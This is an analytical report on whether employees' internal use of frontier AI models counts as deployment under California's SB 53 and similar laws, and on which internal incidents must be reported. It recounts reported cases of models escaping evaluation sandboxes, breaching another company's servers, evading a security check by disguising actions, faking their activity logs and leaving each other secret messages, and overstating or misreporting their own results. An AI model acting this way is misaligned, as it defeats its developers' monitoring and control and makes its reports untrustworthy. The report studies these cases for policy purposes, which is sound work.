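# Whether employees' internal use of frontier AI models counts as deployment for incident reporting

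## What is internal use, and why does it matter whether it is called deployment?

Companies that develop large AI models usually let their own employees use a new model before anyone outside can. Customers may get access weeks or months later, or never. Internal use means use of a model by its developer's own staff for real work such as coding or research, and release means making a model available to customers or the public. Many authors call internal use "internal deployment". That phrase suggests that internal use counts as deployment, which is legally disputed and matters because several laws on advanced AI impose duties when a company "deploys" a model or puts it on the market.

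The dispute matters because lawmakers now require developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report certain accidents to public authorities. The EU's AI Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these three laws and a bill in the US Congress, and finds gaps in all four that could let internal use escape oversight.

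### One model from training towards release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a well-documented case. Anthropic described the order of events in the model's "system card", a document that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic first trained the model on web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. During this process, the company saved copies, called snapshots, and kept a version without safeguards for some tests.

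Evaluation means giving the model tasks in order to measure it. Anthropic's staff and outside groups, including government bodies, tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether it might escape human control. Early signs of unusual ability led the company, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) before giving staff wide access. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. So the company considered internal use dangerous enough to require a check beforehand, well before any decision about customers.

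Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, while work on later snapshots continued. A developer can therefore be training, evaluating and relying on versions of the same model in the same week. Anthropic then gave a small number of partners access to the model for cyber defence, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company did not plan a general release, so Mythos Preview stopped at the stage of limited outside access.

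A successor reached the general public in June 2026, when Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses a coarser scheme with three stages: research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment".

### What employees do with an unreleased model

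In the simplest kind of internal use, an employee asks a chat assistant a question and decides what to do with the answer. A model can also run as an agent that reads files, executes commands and edits code over many steps with little supervision. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a range from support for ordinary staff work, in legal or personnel departments as well as research, to delegation to something like a virtual colleague. According to Kwon and Casper, an agent's permissions can include read access to a company's private code, write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs. An agent that can launch training runs can use the company's computing power and influence the next model it builds.

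Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes this stage in unusual detail. The company collected employees' coding sessions with a nearly final version and published several that it had graded near the middle for value. A researcher who studies the inner workings of models had the model build the tools for an experiment, run the experiment and report graded results. A safeguards engineer had it translate a bank of safety-test prompts into six languages and prepare the accompanying code change. In another session the model, still unreleased, helped test other models by running an evaluation pipeline from earlier work on four internal snapshots.

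To find examples of failure, Anthropic reviewed a sample of 886 day-to-day uses of the same version. In one, an employee launched a change to live systems and asked the model to watch for errors. The model reported that all was well after checking for only one kind of error, and once the problem was clear, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. By Anthropic's automated count, the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of the 886 uses and worked around a block instead of stopping in 9. These numbers are small, and Anthropic was looking for shortcomings, but unlike in a test, somebody was acting on the model's answers each time.

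Employees also seem to rely more on a model when it is more reliable. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than they gave earlier models. Affordances are the tools and permissions a model has. Some of the work goes beyond routine engineering. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

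### Where internal use begins and ends

The most widely borrowed definition comes from Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They say a company deploys a system internally when it makes the system available for "access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but distinguish internal deployment from development, in which people build a tool that is not yet operational. They describe an internally deployed system as "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value". A model on a company server that staff can use but have not yet used meets the definition of Stix and colleagues, while Kwon and Casper seem to require that the model do actual work.

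That gloss also distinguishes internal use from the training and evaluation that come before it. A model may attempt many tasks and receive scores during a training run, and it may write code or attack a practice network during an evaluation, but no employee relies on the results as work. Developers use them to measure the model or train it further. Pistillo draws a similar line for European law between internal deployment and the research, testing and development that precede it.

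Testing and internal use differ in purpose, but a model can do as much damage in a test as it can at work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during internal cybersecurity evaluations, which were run with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full risk. The models escaped their intended confinement and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No employee was using the models for work, so under the definitions above this was an evaluation that went wrong, and a reporting rule written only for "internal use" could miss it.

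Developers do not consistently distinguish internal use from testing, so their labels are weak evidence of which one an activity is. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the company learned from "limited internal use" of one model, although a leading example comes from an internal evaluation. The model was trying to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models. Its instructions were to share results only on the company's messaging system, and it published them in a public code repository instead. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) uses "prerelease testing" to describe work in which the models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible,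 though it is hard to see a migration that a company needed and got as only a test.

The word "exclusively" in the definition also causes trouble. Once Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview, the model was no longer exclusive to its developer, even if employees kept using it in the same way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) drops exclusivity for this sort of reason. It defines an internally deployed model by its "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure, and it counts models that outsiders can also use. This test tracks risk more closely. It also leaves out an unreleased model that only drafts contracts for the legal department, and it requires someone to decide which tasks are privileged. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney,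 Maheshwari et al., 2026) takes a middle course by covering unreleased models, plus released ones that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. For incident reporting, the easiest test to apply after the fact is probably who was using the model and whether they were relying on it.

### How long models stay inside

The best-known figure for the gap between internal availability and public release comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Stix and colleagues cite this as evidence that long internal periods were already happening. The six months included safety testing as well as internal use, so the figure does not show how long employees relied on the model for work. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the gap has since narrowed, citing three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long METR, an outside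 testing organisation, had access before release. Delaney and colleagues concede in a note that staff may have had the model for longer.

The dates for Mythos Preview are firmer. Exactly six weeks passed between 24 February and the announcement on 7 April 2026, which Delaney and colleagues describe as "at least six weeks". A few partners then got access, but the general public never did.

In July 2026, OpenAI documented a newer case involving a model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. During limited and monitored internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not caught. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and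 then restored limited access. When OpenAI published this account, the model had existed inside the company for at least two months, including the pause, and staff access was still limited.

Such models may never be released. Stix and colleagues gave commercial reasons for this in 2025. A company that can automate its own researchers may gain more from keeping a model than from selling it, and keeping the model internal prevents competitors from examining it. Safety has since become another reason. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal-only models, which the developer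 uses or studies without intending to release, are the hard case for any law that applies only from release, because such a law never covers them. It covers pre-release models only once they are released.

### Why the word matters

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to assumptions that AI law took from product regulation: a company develops a product before deploying it, the danger comes from outside use, and duties begin when the product enters the market. Some other fields are regulated differently. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing a medicine and results during the testing.

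In the bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, enforcement may depend on what counts as deployment. The bill's evaluations are meant to look for loss of human control and for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Both could arise inside a company. But Kwon and Casper read the bill's enforcement as applying only when a developer releases a system externally, so a system that only staff use would face none, however capable it is. The laws already in force draw a less sharp line between internal use and external release. SB 53 names internal use separately from its defined term "deploy", and the EU's Act has a category, "putting into service", that can include a provider's own use.

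People often confuse whether internal use counts as deployment under a given law with whether a developer must report an incident that happens during internal use. Not having deployed a model exempts a developer from reporting only if the law ties its reporting duty to deployment. A legislature can exclude internal use from "deployment" and still require a report when a model in internal use causes harm. It can also count internal use as deployment but define reportable events so narrowly that almost nothing inside a company qualifies. Kwon and Casper, for example, read the European rules as requiring a detailed model report when a developer places a model on the market, but serious incident reports throughout the model's lifecycle. Periodic reports are a separate duty, and the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires cover the developer's assessment of risk from internal use, so a regulator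 could read them without learning about a particular incident.

The second question also depends on what kind of event occurred. In ordinary safety usage, an incident is an event that has caused harm, as when OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, such as an agent having permission to delete shared files it has no need to touch. A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. OpenAI found something similar, on a small scale, when it replayed earlier internal sessions to test its new monitoring. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on one machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Statutes use their own terms, "critical safety incident" in California and "serious incident" in the EU, and neither exactly matches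 the everyday meaning of "incident".

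## Is internal use deployment under California's SB 53?

Internal use is not deployment under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. A developer deploys a model only when it gives outsiders access, however much work the model does for its own staff. But the law also gives developers several duties that explicitly cover internal use, and these apply even if the model is never deployed. The developer publishes its general plan for managing the risk from internal use and sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state in confidence.

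### What "deploy" means

The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. None of these definitions depends on release, so a company can be a frontier developer before it has any customers.

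SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, according to the statutory text reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack. Providing access does not count if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model.

Under the definition, Anthropic staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview was not deployment, because staff are not third parties. The outside groups that tested the model were third parties, but their purpose was evaluation, which the exclusion covers. The partners that later got access were to use the model for cyber defence, so giving them access seems to have been deployment, even without a general release.

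The exclusion matters only for third parties. A developer does not have to argue that its employees are testing a model rather than working with it, because neither activity involves a third party. The dispute over whether internal use is a test phase therefore does not affect how California's definition applies.

The statute does not define "third party", so some cases are less clear. A contractor who uses an unreleased model to write the developer's code works much as an employee does but is legally separate. The statute counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, towards the $500 million threshold, but it does not settle whether a sister company that runs the model for its own business is a third party. The word "primary" is also open to interpretation. An early customer may both build a model into its products and report the model's failures, and the developer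 will usually judge which purpose is primary.

### The public report that staff use does not trigger

The definition matters most for the transparency report. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a frontier developer must publish this report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card that contains the same information.

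Employee use alone does not trigger any of these requirements. For Mythos Preview, the report was due when partners got access, not when employees did. For a model that is only used internally, no report is ever due. The report must include the release date, but not when employees began using the model or what they used it for, so a reader could not reconstruct the internal stage from a report that met only the legal minimum.

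The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* describes the law as focused on "deployment-stage obligations", in contrast to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required safety protocols before training began. This description fits the public reports on individual models, but it fits less well with what a large developer must do inside the company. The explainer also notes that the developer's framework has to cover internal use.

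### Duties that attach to internal use

SB 53 treats internal use as a possible source of disaster. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

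- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The list of activities names "use" separately from "deployment", and the word would add little if "deployment" already included a company's own use.

Only large frontier developers have duties that mention internal use. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Finally, it must address the security of unreleased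 model weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

A large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it specifies "another reasonable schedule" and tells OES in writing.

The state can penalize a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to transmit a required document or follow its own framework, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This prohibition has no exception for confidential filings, so it should cover the summaries.

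But developers have wide discretion over content. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. This discretion extends to the summaries, because the duty covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk but does not require one. That requirement has to come from the framework, which the company writes. A company whose framework requires an assessment of every model before staff get it will have much more to summarise than one whose framework requires only a yearly review. A framework that required no assessment would probably break the law, since it has to describe an approach to assessing this risk.

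A frontier developer below the revenue threshold needs no framework and sends no summaries, but it must still report critical safety incidents, the severe events that SB 53 defines. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could therefore train a frontier model and use it heavily for its own research without telling the state anything about the risk, unless a critical safety incident occurred. Legislators widened this gap in 2025 when they raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

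### How much turns on "extensively"

Kwon and Casper call the undefined word "extensively" a critical ambiguity. They suggest that a threshold could depend on how long or how much staff use a model, how deeply the company integrates it, or how far people rely on its output. These measures can conflict. If three researchers let a model launch training runs, few people are using it, but it is deeply integrated. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during "limited internal use", which a company in that position could reasonably conclude was not extensive.

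SB 53 mentions extensive internal use only in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision. The item on managing risk from internal use and the duty to send summaries do not have that qualifier, so a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use limited. The problem is therefore narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations.

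The vagueness could instead delay or prevent a check before staff get access. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide staff access is the kind of step that fits this item. But Kwon and Casper point out that a developer can move gradually from experimenting with a model to relying on it in its operations, and a developer that adds one team at a time may never reach an obvious moment for a review.

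The statute does not define "internal use" either. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal commentary, suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a frontier model. This reading fits the text poorly, because a model can circumvent oversight whether or not anyone has modified it, and "use it extensively internally" is an odd way to describe an update. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also justified the summaries by quoting an expert working group on "internal deployment", which suggests that legislators had ordinary staff use in mind. Still, a developer could be unsure whether the phrase covers activities close to training, such as having a model generate data for its successor.

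### What a summary can miss

Developers can change an internal model more often than a released one, because no customer depends on a stable version. SB 53 leaves developers to define in their frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its capabilities may have changed a lot, though the company can treat each change as immaterial.

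The gap is wider than this example suggests for a model that only staff use. Under the statute, a "substantially modified" model requires a new transparency report only when it is deployed, so even a change the developer considered substantial would require no new public report while use remained internal. The periodic summary to OES is the only scheduled filing likely to cover the change, and only if the developer has made a new assessment.

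Three months is also longer than some internal stages. If a company files every thirteen weeks, on dates unrelated to its model schedule, a six-week stage like Mythos Preview's has a 6 in 13 chance of including a filing date. OES could easily read about the risks of a model's internal use after outsiders had the model.

The summaries may also contain little that OES can check. Kwon and Casper observe that the law does not require developers to hand over evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs, and that regulators have no independent way to verify a company's account. If a developer redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the removed information for five years. The same section has no such rule for the assessments behind a confidential summary, though investigators might want to see those assessments after an accident.

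SB 53 also does not require developers to register, so the law gives OES no official list of companies that should be filing. New York's RAISE Act creates a register of developers, but it does not identify their internal models. In California, every large developer must publish a framework on its website, and these frameworks partly substitute for a register.

### How the assessments became confidential

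An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for internally used models. By the version of 5 September 2025, legislators had replaced that requirement with confidential summaries to OES. The committee's analysis, prepared for a hearing six days later, lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

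The analysis does not explain which objections led to this change, but a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups gives some idea. Even after the bill was amended, the groups called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the information, so that transparency "could unintentionally make us less safe".

In support, they quoted the expert working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, which advised care in disclosing specific details about concrete vulnerabilities. But in the same passage, the group accepted that developers can make general details about risks public without undermining security. For internal use, that advice seems to favour publishing a general account and withholding the particulars, which is roughly how SB 53 treats released models.

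Legislators kept a filing requirement because transparency reports cover only released models and, according to the committee, the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. The working group had argued that oversight should extend to internal testing and safety controls because capable systems may learn to deceive people and circumvent oversight. Anthropic, which supported the bill, mentioned the confidential summaries without objection and said the bill would formalise practices many developers already followed. In its letter, it called the models in question "internally-deployed", although under the bill's definition their developers have not deployed them.

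One reasonable argument for confidentiality is that a company may describe a weakness more frankly if competitors and attackers will not read the description. But the public benefits only if someone at OES examines what the company writes and can act on it.

### What happens to the filings at OES

Developers use a secure web portal to report critical safety incidents and submit periodic summaries of their internal-use assessments, according to Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The page does not include a count of either, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether every large developer has filed.

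SB 53 requires OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, according to the reporting provisions that Counsel Stack reproduces. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them.

The provisions contain much less about how the state should use the summaries. OES must review developers' incident reports, but it is not required to review their internal-use summaries. The Attorney General and OES may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. Kwon and Casper seem to treat this power as covering the summaries too, but the provision does not mention summaries. From 2027 OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised annual report, which covers only incidents. SB 53 therefore does not expressly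 provide a way for legislators to see the internal-use summaries.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they are told. More than a year after the law's enactment, the report still treats how detailed frameworks must be and how to triage incident information as choices for California to make. Two of its thirteen writers have since joined organisations with a stake in those choices, one joining OES and the other Anthropic. The description "trust but verify" fits the internal-use summaries poorly, because SB 53 provides for OES to receive them but gives it no express means of verifying them.

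The public evidence on how the law works in practice concerns other parts of it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the compromise of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the threshold for incident reporting. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group could make that allegation because anyone can compare a public commitment with what a company has published, but only the company and a few people at OES can make that comparison for a confidential summary.

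The law's yearly review is unlikely to settle these questions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of "deploy" is not on that list, and the law does not define "internal use" or "extensively". In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state recommended independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, but that recommendation is not yet law.

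## Which events in internal use must be reported under US state laws?

Developers have to report very little of what can go wrong in internal use. SB 53's reporting duty covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, including models that only its staff use, so it doesn't depend on whether internal use counts as deployment. But the law defines only four kinds of incident as critical. Three require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed two alarming events in July 2026, and California officials concluded that the more serious one, the break-in at Hugging Face, did not meet the threshold.

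### A duty that does not depend on deployment

The provisions that Counsel Stack reproduces require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The duty covers any such incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whatever the developer's revenue, and does not mention deployment, release or customers. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The last requirement implies that incidents inside the company are not exempt.

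A shorter deadline applies when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. That authority does not have to be OES, so one incident could require two disclosures.

Both deadlines run from discovery, but the statute does not settle what a developer must have discovered. An injury is usually obvious, but with deception, staff may notice odd behaviour in a log weeks before anyone concludes that the model was hiding something and this affected catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it reached that conclusion. But SB 53 allows developers to amend a report when they learn more, which weakens the case for waiting.

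The computing threshold leaves out some models that staff use or test. A model early in its first training run may not yet have passed 10^26 operations, and the law encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic described three cases in which the company's models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Guru said that one of the models was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold was still in the right place.

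Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the confidential portal that Cal OES runs for developers, though OES may choose whether to review their reports. This route could help when a model harms an outside company. Hugging Face, for example, could have used it. It helps less with internal use, which outsiders rarely see. There, employees are the main source of information besides the developer. Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation.

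### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces cover the following events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

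SB 53's reporting rule for stolen weights is surprisingly weak. The law makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they must report a theft, even of the most capable model, only once it leads to an injury. That injury might happen months later and in another country, and the developer might never connect it to the theft.

Harm from a catastrophic risk has the highest bar for reporting, set by the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds in the law's definition of that risk. Property includes intangible property, so lost or damaged data could count towards the $1 billion, although the definitions give no method for valuing it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a government would already know about such a large disaster. Officials could still learn from a report that a model was responsible, which may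 not be obvious from outside, but the report would come too late to prevent the disaster.

Loss of control has a much lower threshold, because an injury to one person is enough. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, confused the two categories when she described loss of control as requiring 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The statute does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's John Lindsay told the committee that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings, and that relevant factors include whether the model was still pursuing the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it.

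Models in internal use mostly work on code, data and experiments, so they are unlikely to injure anyone directly. An agent that deletes a company's research or copies itself to an outside server could do serious damage without causing a reportable loss of control.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed, as in a near miss. Some accounts of the law omit it. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a similar description. Both descriptions imply that a harmless event in internal use is never reportable, but under the statute deception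 can make one reportable.

The deception category is still narrow. A model that openly ignores an instruction has not used a deceptive technique. Misleading the employee it is working for is not enough either. The Anthropic model that reported all was well after checking for only one kind of error gave its user false assurance, but it was not subverting the company's controls. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer could get different results by comparing the model with its predecessor, with the developer's earlier assessment of the same model, or with the best models already on sale.

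The exclusion for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately test whether models will deceive them, and they might test less if they had to report every positive result to the state. KQED recounts a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the request and reached the wider internet. The test was meant to elicit the escape, but the extra steps are harder to classify. They would matter under SB 53 only if they involved deceiving Anthropic. The exclusion should rarely apply to ordinary internal use, because employees doing their work are not trying to provoke deception.

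### OpenAI's paused model

The long-running OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture is the clearest test of these rules, because OpenAI saw the unwanted behaviour during internal use. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused staff access to the model and had begun restoring limited access several weeks before the disclosure. SB 53 had been in force since 1 January. Its reporting duty applied to the model if the model exceeded the computing threshold, as a leading developer's newest model very likely would.

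OpenAI's account gives no sign of injuries, theft of the weights or damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could make the episode reportable.

The public posting of benchmark results, one of the two main examples, doesn't fit that category well. The model had to get out of a restricted environment to publish them, which was a failure of control, but OpenAI describes no attempt to hide the posting. The model was following the benchmark's instructions, which conflicted with OpenAI's.

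The other example comes closer. An automated security check blocked the model from obtaining other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model then disguised what it was doing so that the check would not recognise it. It said openly, in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, that it was circumventing the check. That openness is a good defence if deception means giving a person a false belief, but the statute refers to techniques that subvert "controls or monitoring", which are often automated. Disguising an action from the developer's own security software seems to fit those words, even if the user could read about it afterwards.

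The evaluation exclusion would probably not help OpenAI, because neither task was designed to elicit deception. The public posting happened during an internal evaluation of the model's skill at training models, and the attempt to obtain private solutions seems to have arisen while the model was solving an assigned problem.

The larger obstacle to calling the episode reportable is the need to show catastrophic risk. The examples involve benchmark results and test answers, which are several steps away from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Still, OpenAI thought the failures serious enough to withdraw the model from staff, and it is worrying that a model that works alone for days persists in getting around controls. On the public facts, the episode was probably not reportable, although a cautious lawyer might have advised filing anyway.

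SB 53 does not separately require a developer to tell the state when it withdraws a model from its own staff for safety reasons. The episode might have appeared in one of OpenAI's quarterly summaries on internal use if the company had assessed the risk and chosen to include it.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face caused far more damage, but it arose from a cybersecurity evaluation, not internal use. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. According to the Assembly's background paper, which quotes reporting by Politico, the models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

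OpenAI (2026) first attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company corrected this account, saying the second model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, identifies the prototype as the main driver of the intrusion. A law that applied to models only after release would therefore not have covered the prototype.

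The agents (the many copies of the models running at once) executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. None of this injured anyone, and no public estimate of the loss approaches $1 billion. As with the paused model, the only possible basis for a mandatory report is deception.

In July, soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, Arnold and Llerena checked whether the breach met each part of that category. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because they had bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the models might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside the company knew then whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

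Evidence published afterwards makes deception considerably more likely. In September, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that METR, the outside testing organisation, had found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a plain example of a technique that undermines monitoring. The statute concerns the techniques a model used against its developer and does not require hostility, so faking logs could count even if the agents only wanted a better test score.

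Commentators disagree about the evaluation exclusion. KQED describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that a test of advanced hacking can be expected to elicit evasion of controls, but the models also evaded OpenAI's real controls, which were not part of the exercise.

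Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. The breach shows that models can attack real systems on their own, but most improvements in capability also raise the potential for harm, and Arnold and Llerena judge the event a long way from mass injury or the required property damage. There is also a reasonable argument that the breach did increase the risk. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the breach involved both. OpenAI itself called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The lack of injuries doesn't settle the question, because if injury were required, the deception category would add nothing to the other three. The answer depends on how much the breach changed the odds of a far larger event, and SB 53 leaves the developer to judge that first.

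If OpenAI had filed a report, it would also have had to state whether the incident was associated with "internal use". Because staff were only testing the models, the accurate answer would probably have been no. OES might then have wrongly inferred that the incident came from a released product.

The date of discovery would also have been hard to determine. According to Axios, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. If that alert counted as discovery, a report would have been due on 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was still under way. If discovery came only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, the deadline would have fallen around the beginning of August. An early report might have prompted someone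 to stop the evaluation. But OpenAI knew much less in late June about what the agents were doing, so it would have had a stronger argument that nothing reportable had happened yet.

### Whether OES received a report

The best evidence on the Hugging Face breach is the testimony of Jonathan Snow, the deputy director of OES who oversees its homeland security work. Snow told the August hearing that the state had learned of the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through voluntary public disclosure, not through a legal reporting obligation. Asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow did not name one. He said OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold".

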